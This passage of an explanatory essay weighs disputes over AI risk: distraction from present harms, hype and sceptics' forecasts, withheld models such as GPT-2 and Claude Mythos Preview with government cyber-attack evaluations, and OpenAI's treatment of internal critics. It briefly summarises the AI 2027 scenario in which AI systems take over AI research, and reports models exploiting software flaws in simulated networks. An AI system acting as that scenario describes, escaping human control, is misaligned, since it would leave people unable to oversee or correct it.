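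The objection works well against arguments that count 100 trillion future people, but less well against the case for delay, which can rest on the lives of people now alive. That case still relies on guesses, but governments also have to guess when they prepare for nuclear war.

According to Loi and colleagues, longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method. Their own paper contains a counterexample, since it suggests that violations of human rights could weaken democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against threats to everyone's survival. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that harms from existing AI can worsen other existential risks. A longtermist who found this convincing would have a reason, by her own method, to work on present harms.

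Loi and colleagues also think extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. But talking about extinction may also encourage lawmakers to restrict these companies, and the superintelligence bill in Congress would cost them a great deal.

AlgorithmWatch proposes assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights. It has also investigated data centres and working conditions, and found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably cover regional candidates in Germany. The best argument for this work is probably that it is useful whether or not anyone can build superintelligence.

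### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many of these critics claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms already happening. In 2023 the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asked why people should not care about both. Whether people can do so in practice is an empirical question. Attention is limited, but worrying about one danger from AI may also lead someone to notice others.

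Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses in advance. Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and the samples were balanced by gender and political views. The first study had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

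In each study, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. The P value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

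| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the second study's result for impact suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely. However, each participant in the second study rated one immediate harm, while those in the third rated all of them.

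The headlines had a modest effect even on beliefs about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. A stronger or longer exposure might have affected worry about immediate harms too. In the third study, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and expected both to have about equally large impacts.

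The paper's title overstates these results. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems. The study refutes only the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which ordinary people worry less about bias or job losses because they have just read about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats it as a refutation of the claim as a whole.

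Participants in the experiments could rate every danger highly, but legislators have limited time for hearings and foundations must divide fixed budgets. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, regulatory attention and institutions' agendas. Other studies give some idea of what journalists and officials pay attention to, but do not isolate the effect of extinction warnings.

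*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the US articles on AI's negative effects, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harm, 20.2% covered discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% covered safety, a category that includes both extinction and ordinary technical failures. So extinction did not dominate the coverage, though it might still have displaced some stories about other harms. The paper's totals for the whole period cannot show whether it did.

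Local officials in the United States became more willing to regulate AI while warnings about extinction were spreading. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 officials in 2022 and again in mid-2023, in which support for regulation rose from 56% to 74%. Most officials also wanted stricter data privacy rules (80%) and audits of hiring software for bias (52%). This counts against the idea that the warnings greatly distracted officials from other harms, but ChatGPT was released between the surveys and probably explains much of the change.

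Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read all 18 published reports by state AI committees and found that the reports emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks, which were discussed briefly and vaguely. In these committees, enthusiasm about economic growth may distract more from present harms such as discrimination than warnings about superintelligence do.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds the distraction claim largely unsupported. The paper notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that California's governor signed laws on deepfakes while vetoing the bill on catastrophic risk. Uuk has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but the order and the laws are on the public record. The best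 example in support of the distraction claim is Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers. That is reasonable, but biased software and exploited workers are also international problems, and ministers could have given them more time.

The evidence that concern about extinction diverts money from work on other harms is thin. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research. Müller and Spielkamp trace this figure, in the web version's notes, to a 2023 post on LessWrong. The sum does not show that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination. DAIR did not lose its support when extinction became a popular subject. The Ford Foundation gave it $1 million over three years in 2021 and another $1.1 million over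 two years in August 2023. A better test would compare many foundations' grants before and after the warnings of 2023 to see whether those that began funding work on extinction cut their spending on other harms from AI.

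## Withheld models and sceptics' forecasts, checked against results

AI companies have more than once announced that a model was too dangerous to release, and critics have called these announcements advertising. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute while only the company has the model, but they later got access to two of the best-known withheld models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Some forecasts by AI's sceptics and enthusiasts can also now be checked against results.

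### Criti-hype and the opposite mistake

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype in 2021 for criticism that repeats a company's sales pitch as a threat. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is extraordinarily good at making people buy things. Critics who warn that Meta has a "mind-control ray" are making much the same claim, and investors may find it more convincing when Meta's enemies make it.

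Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, with Vinsel as guest, applies the idea to AI. Its introduction suggests that people predict ruin from a technology "when they're selling something". That may be true of a lab's chief executive, but not of Yudkowsky or the many worried researchers who have no lab to promote.

Vinsel also thinks critics choose the wrong subjects. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises a 2024 essay in which he accuses progressive academics of condemning present harms in public while studying fashionable technologies that few people use yet. Language models no longer fit that description, because hundreds of millions of people use them.

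People can also go wrong by denying abilities that a technology has. Danilo Campos, quoted in Willison (2023), warned critics against saying that AI is useless or produces nonsense. He argued that anyone who has used the tools successfully knows this is false and will then distrust other criticism of AI. Denial can also leave people unprepared. A company that believes AI cannot find flaws in its software has no reason to repair them faster.

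### Newton's two camps

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton accused many of AI's critics of this kind of denial. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, he divided critics into those who think AI "is fake and sucks" and those who, like him, think it is "real and dangerous". ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and technology companies planned to spend $250 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Newton also kept a file of surprising uses, such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice and piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. He thought that people who expected it all to collapse were focusing on what AI did worst while engineers improved what it did best.

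Newton's main example was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, who had said that AI would "soon flame out". Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 later answered them all correctly. Newton quoted Scott Alexander's account of how this keeps happening. A sceptic finds an easy task that a new model fails and says the task needs true intelligence. A bigger model then does the task, and the sceptic finds another.

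Marcus told Newton that companies had trained newer models on the exact questions he published, and that the models still missed slight variations. This could easily be true of any given question. Someone could check by writing new questions of the same kind, but neither man wrote any in this exchange.

Marcus replies in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that Newton's choice between "fake" and "dangerous" is a false dichotomy. A program that cannot tell truth from falsehood can still write propaganda, and an army might use an unreliable one to choose targets. He also rejects the opinions Newton attributed to him. He expects AGI to arrive eventually, though not soon and not just from making language models bigger. He would bet heavily that bigger models are bringing smaller gains, but he "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argues that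 even a 5% chance that he is wrong would justify preparing immediately, with regulation and a global treaty.

So the two men hardly disagree about what governments should do, though they disagree sharply about the technology. Newton concedes that Marcus does not exactly say AI is fake and complains that his arguments are useful to people who do, but that is not evidence against the arguments.

In *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, the journalist Edward Ongweso Jr. (2024) objects that Newton bundles together any software that needs a lot of computing power and uses its successes to defend chatbots. Marcus makes a similar point, and it weakens Newton's list considerably, because the success of a specialised program that detects tuberculosis is little evidence of what the next version of ChatGPT will do. Ongweso also complains that Newton ignored OpenAI's finances and existing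 harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. Neither objection changes the fact that hundreds of millions of people had found a use for ChatGPT.

Newton's title implies that sceptics find their view comforting. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, explains why it need not be. A technology can do harm by working as intended on a huge scale, but also by failing after important institutions have come to rely on it, so someone who says that a product does not work may be warning of harm. American police departments spent millions on ShotSpotter, a system meant to locate gunfire. Its error rates stayed too high, and a 2024 audit found that it wasted New York officers' time.

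Newton's division into two camps also leaves out many people. In a reply, the educator Benjamin Riley counted at least nine groups of sceptics. Willison (2024) recommends the reply in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* and places himself in a group that enjoys studying what the models can and cannot do.

### Whether hype is the right target

Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, attacked AI hype in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They treat "AI" as a marketing label for many different technologies and regard promises of paradise and warnings of extinction as two forms of the same exaggeration. They want people to ask exactly what a product automates and who benefits, and they recommend ridiculing the companies' grander claims.

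A police department that had asked such questions about ShotSpotter might have saved its money. But the book's general approach is less useful for assessing a specific new claim. Someone who assumes that every alarming statement from a lab is exaggerated is judging the next model's capabilities before anyone has tested them.

The value of ridicule is also doubtful. Karpf thinks it is a proper way to treat the powerful. The technology writer Anil Dash, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, agrees with the substance of nearly every common criticism of AI but says that competing to be scathing "has done zero to slow down adoption". Dash is probably right that it has done little, though he admits that companies also drive adoption by bundling AI with other products, and nobody knows how many people would use AI if its critics had been more polite.

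Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who wrote the book *Why We Fear AI*, share many of Bender and Hanna's political concerns but think hype is the wrong thing to attack. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* defines hype as a promise that a tool can do something it cannot. Blix and Glimmer argue that ending all such promises would solve hardly any of the problems, because the harm comes from what powerful people are trying to do with AI.

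One of their examples is the US State Department's use of AI to find foreign students whose visas it might cancel over what they have said online. The software will flag some of the wrong people. But if officials want more deportations and want students to keep quiet, mistakes may even help, since nobody can be sure of being safe. A more accurate program would remove the errors and leave the policy in place.

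They make a similar argument about wages. An employer can use the threat of replacement to hold down pay even if the replacement would do worse work, because customers often accept lower quality at a lower price. Blix and Glimmer agree with Bender and Hanna that boasts about automation are advertising. They add that it is aimed at investors and corporate customers, and that workers hear it as a threat.

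This is a good reason not to stop at showing that a company has exaggerated, but what AI can do still matters. A union negotiating over job cuts needs to know whether the software can do the work, because an employer who replaces essential staff with a bad product may soon have to hire them back. Blix and Glimmer also make a technical claim, that AI is inherently unsuited to telling "bullshit" from anything else. But in computer security, at least, a model can often check its own work, because an attack on software either succeeds or fails.

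### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the model's writing as "of unprecedented quality" and sometimes close to human. It also reports that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam, so it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training code and data. Seven people wrote the announcement, including Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all helped found Anthropic two years later.

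According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers "without backing them up". That was the better criticism because it holds whatever OpenAI's motives were. Outsiders could not test the model without access to it.

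OpenAI had claimed less than its critics implied. It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and expected some other researchers to be able to reproduce the model. It wanted to limit how many people did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, a date Synced (2019) confirms. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, says the gaps between releases gave the lab time to study the risks and benefits of each size.

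By November OpenAI had evidence that misuse was possible. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the previous, smaller version 6.72, so releasing the full version seemed to add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make the model write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and other extremists. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI did not consider the detector good enough to use alone.

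OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of GPT-2, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The delay in releasing the model probably does not explain the lack of harm, because other groups had released larger language models since August. The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be useful to spammers. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more coherently, and by 2024 Marcus was listing misinformation and scams among the harms of generative AI. OpenAI was too worried about GPT-2, but it correctly predicted how people would misuse later models.

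### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, in which companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase would use a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic said the model was a leap forward in both finding flaws and working out how to exploit them. The company claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not plan to offer the model to the public, but hoped to release others of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

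Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", a charge other critics would make that September about the labs' calls for a slowdown. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. The comparison was a little unfair, since Anthropic was giving the participants in its plan $100 million in credit for using the model. Altman was also talking about a competitor, and his own company had faced the same accusation over GPT-2. Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction to Mythos as drama, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*.

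People who worked with software were less dismissive. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, Willison thought the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off for letting trusted teams prepare. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* found that security experts took the model's abilities seriously, though some doubted the most alarming claims.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been running such tests since 2023, got access to the model and published its results in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The institute estimated that the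 whole exercise would take a human about 20 hours.

In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also completed a different simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, only that it could attack small, weakly defended ones once it had access to them. These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, but they do not show that releasing it would have caused a disaster.

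Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and treated the two abilities separately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests that mostly measure how well a model exploits known flaws. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had described as equally good, was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5.

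The evidence about finding flaws is much less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase its model.

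Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used piece of software that had already been checked very thoroughly, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier tools. But Mozilla rated it on par with elite security researchers, although it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI suspects that the model's main advantage in this work is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at distinguishing serious flaws from minor ones.

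So Anthropic was right about the model's ability to exploit flaws, but may have exaggerated how much better the model was at finding them. The announcement was also excellent publicity. Altman's charge may therefore be partly true, but people who concluded from it that the model was nothing special were wrong.

Two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) points out that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. The release does not show that the earlier warning was false, though the timing invites suspicion. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release such models with safeguards, and in October it was still reserving its most advanced cyber capabilities, with fewer automatic blocks, for security professionals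 it had approved.

### A biology trial

Labs also warn that AI could help beginners make biological weapons. The quick knowledge tests that Anthropic's models now pass cannot show whether they are right, because answering a question is different from doing laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues tested this difference in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of biology laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had to rely on the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the whole series, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

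The trial did not confirm that the models made novices more dangerous. But so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a real effect, and the AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The results suggest that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. The trial does not show how much those models would help someone with training, and labs have released much stronger models since.

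This is still a much better test of the warning than the knowledge quizzes, because it compares people who had AI with similar people who did not. That comparison matters because a frightening answer from a chatbot adds little danger if anyone could have found the same information with a search engine.

### Forecasts that have come due

Sceptics and enthusiasts have both made confident forecasts that failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. That did not happen, and Karpf says it is good that nobody listened. Enthusiasts also expected GPT-5 in the summer of 2024, and it arrived a year late.

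Marcus had predicted that language models would bring diminishing returns, and at the end of 2024 Karpf judged him right. That judgement would be harder to defend now. In 2024 Marcus had named mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that nobody had "remotely robustly solved". On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the best model scored about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. By September 2026 the best score had reached 97.6%, on a corrected set of problems.

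But Marcus had also told Newton that if generative AI improved, the reason would probably be something "beyond more data and compute". A company that raises its score with new training methods as well as more computing power has arguably done what he said would be necessary. Nearly every new model includes some new method, though, so unless Marcus says in advance which methods count as more of the same, no test score could show that he was wrong.

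Forecasts with numbers are much easier to judge. Experts forecast that AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and it solved 33%.

The AI Security Institute also underestimated progress, although it was measuring a trend. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

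The best-known forecast from the other side is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Real progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace at the first grading and about 75% at a later one. A development forecast for two years after publication would take about three years at the slower pace and two years and eight months at the faster one.

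The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but someone who planned for it would have been better prepared than someone who expected progress to stop. It also gave dates for so many developments that critics could estimate how wrong it was, which nobody can do with a prediction that AI will "soon flame out".

These few cases do not show which side forecasts better in general. The failed forecasts suggest that expertise does little to prevent such errors, since the people who underestimated LiveCodeBench Pro were experts and Hinton is one of the most distinguished researchers in the field.

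### What makes a claim checkable

A checkable claim needs a date and a result that would count against it. Marcus said in 2023 that the generative AI industry "could" come to a fairly swift end, at least at the valuations of the time. No result could prove this wrong, because "could" allows for the opposite and "fairly swift" sets no deadline. The radiologist forecast was a much worse prediction, but it was a better kind of claim because it could be checked, and by 2021 everyone could see that it had failed.

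The claim also has to identify the system. Much of the argument over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 came from people testing different versions under the same name. The same problem arises when someone uses the biology trial to argue that today's models are harmless.

A claim that AI will make something easier also needs a comparison. In the biology trial, the comparison was a group with ordinary internet access. For Mythos Preview, it would be an older model searching the same software on the same budget. Nobody had published that comparison, so Epoch AI could not reach a firm conclusion about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws.

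Warnings are also hard to check because people act on them. If a lab withholds a model and nothing terrible happens, the model may have been harmless or the lab may have prevented the harm. Testing what the model can do is therefore better than waiting to see what damage it causes. Independent testers need access before the release, and the lab must let them publish results it does not like. In 2019 outsiders had to take much of OpenAI's concern on trust for months, whereas the AI Security Institute published its first results on Mythos Preview within weeks.

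A lab could warn, for example, that "by the end of 2027, our best model will complete the institute's simulated attack in at least half its attempts, even with active defenders." People could then check whether the lab was right, even if they disagreed about how much danger this would mean.

### What a failed forecast costs

A failed forecast is a reason to take the speaker's next warning less seriously, but usually not to ignore it. We can use an invented case to calculate how much less seriously to take it.

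Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be reliable or to be guessing. A reliable speaker's forecasts are right 80% of the time and a guesser's 50%. A reliable speaker also warns about 80% of real dangers and 20% of harmless things, while a guesser warns about half of each. The listener starts with a 10% belief that a new model is dangerous. On average, the speaker would warn about 65% of real dangers and 35% of harmless models, so after a warning the listener's belief should be

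(0.1 × 0.65) / (0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.35) = 17%

Each failed forecast makes it more likely that the speaker is guessing, and so makes the next warning less informative.

| Earlier failed forecasts | Chance that the speaker is reliable | Belief in danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 17% |
| One | 29% | 14% |
| Two | 14% | 12% |
| Three | 6% | 11% |

One failure roughly halves the warning's effect on the listener's belief, from a rise of 7 points to less than 4. After three failures, the warning has almost no effect. The listener's belief never falls below the original 10%, though, because a bad forecaster's warning is not evidence of safety. People who cite an old false alarm as evidence that the new model is harmless are therefore mistaken.

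The loss should be smaller if the speaker was openly unsure. OpenAI called its decision on GPT-2 an experiment and said it might be wrong, so it deserves less blame than if it had said a flood of fake news was certain. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance is not proved wrong when it doesn't happen, but someone who gives ten events a 10% chance each and sees none of them happen should start to wonder whether the estimates were too high.

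What the speaker got wrong also matters. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a good reason to doubt the dates he predicts, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence, which is a separate question. Similarly, Marcus may have been too pessimistic about language models and still be right that they discriminate and spread propaganda.

Executives and critics face different consequences when they are wrong. Karpf points out that technology executives make grand predictions partly to attract money, which they need not return if the predictions fail. He would therefore judge people more strictly the more power they have. A critic without a product mostly risks losing credibility, and Campos worries that exaggerated dismissals also damage the credibility of other critics.

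This calculation applies only to warnings that people have to take on trust. Someone who distrusted Anthropic entirely because some of its people had been involved in the GPT-2 episode would still have had to explain the AI Security Institute's results. A speaker with a poor record can avoid much of the problem by giving the evidence to someone with a better record.

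## How OpenAI treated its critics, 2023 to 2025

The public depends on insiders and watchdogs to learn whether an AI company skipped a safety check or misled its directors, because outside testers can measure only what a model does. OpenAI clashed with a member of its board in 2023, with departing employees in 2024 and with nonprofit critics in 2025.

### A director's paper on costly signals

Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board and worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. A developer's promise to be careful does little to convince listeners, who know that a careless developer would make the same promise. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper,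 treats this as a general problem that can lead to war when states cannot convince each other of their intentions.

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. Toner and her co-authors described four kinds.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test AI models |
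| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, for as long as it keeps going | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it may recover them | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

The definition fits tying hands best. Anthropic's old promise to pause was an example, and Anthropic damaged its reputation when it withdrew the promise in 2026. By contrast, a company that builds a testing facility has spent the money whether or not it later backs down. The spending is persuasive because a company that did not care about testing would probably have saved the money.

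When OpenAI released GPT-4, it also published a long account of the model's risks, called a system card. Toner and her co-authors wrote that researchers had received the system card well, but that it did less to show OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. In OpenAI's defence, they wrote that the company had done less safety testing for ChatGPT presumably because other customers were already using the model behind it.

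*Decoding Intentions* was more favourable to Anthropic for delaying the release of Claude. The paper praised the delay for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had seemed to provoke, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. The paper classed the delay as an installment cost, which makes sense because Anthropic gave up possible income for as long as it waited.

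Altman thought the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, especially while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote to colleagues in an email cited by The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023). Toner replied that it was an academic paper, though she later told the board she wished she had phrased some of it better. According to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), she told the other directors about the paper only after Altman complained.

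Altman's objection had some merit, because regulators could quote a director against the company and Toner could have warned her colleagues first. But OpenAI's board ran a charity and owed its loyalty to the charity's mission, not to investors. Directors can do little to check the chief executive if they may never say that a competitor handled a release better.

Altman then tried to get Toner off the board. According to Fortune (2024), she later claimed that he "started lying to other board members" to do it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* repeats a similar account from The New Yorker, in which he played directors off against each other. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that he admitted being clumsy but denied trying to manipulate the board.

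The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Toner's paper was a small part of the reason. According to Fortune, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that after years of such behaviour, the four directors who fired Altman could no longer believe what he told them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey, gives an example from the winter before the firing. Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Ilya Sutskever, another of the four directors, testified in 2026 that he had spent months gathering evidence against Altman, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

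If Toner's account is accurate, the paper mattered because of how Altman reacted to it. By misleading other directors about it, he would have given them a new example of the dishonesty they already suspected. They would probably have fired him eventually without that example, though perhaps not that November.

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, it gave the public almost no examples of what he had done. Nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave, and OpenAI reinstated him within five days. Helen Toner lost her board seat. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI did not publish a full report, so outsiders could not judge the evidence.

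### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Sutskever resigned, followed by Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Former employees would not discuss the departures. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper of Vox, who discovered why. OpenAI's exit agreement forbade people who left from ever criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed.

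Someone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For some, this was worth millions of dollars. In two cases that Vox examined, the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, left OpenAI that April and refused to sign. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal showed that he was sincere, since hardly anyone would give up so much for the right to make a complaint they did not believe. He could still have been wrong about the danger.

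Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He claimed that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox obtained documents with both men's signatures. One, which Hasnain reproduces in part, is a letter signed by Kwon telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units.

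According to Gizmodo, the documents suggest that Altman knew OpenAI was threatening people's savings to keep them quiet. They are not proof, because executives sign papers they have not read. But whether he knew makes only a limited difference to an outsider, because if he did not, he had still given the company that power by signing documents without noticing what they allowed.

OpenAI retreated quickly. According to Best of AI, which summarises Vox's reporting, it assured former employees that their equity was safe and that they were free to criticise the company. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his stake. This is one of the clearest cases in which criticism of an AI lab achieved something. OpenAI might have changed the agreements anyway, if Kwon's team had really found the problem, but it began releasing former employees from their promises only after Vox had published the terms.

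### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI. Six withheld their names, including every signatory who was still at OpenAI.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these mostly cover illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

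1. Not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested equity.
2. To create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let current and former employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

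Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AGI, but the letter revealed no particular danger that outsiders could investigate. This is its main weakness, and the title of Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points to it. The omission may be unavoidable, since the details that would make a warning convincing are often confidential. The second commitment is a good response because an independent expert could check a confidential claim and report whether it was serious without publishing the company's secrets.

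OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. California later wrote some of this protection into law. SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. The letter may have helped, but legislators had other reasons to protect whistleblowers in an AI safety bill.

### The subpoenas

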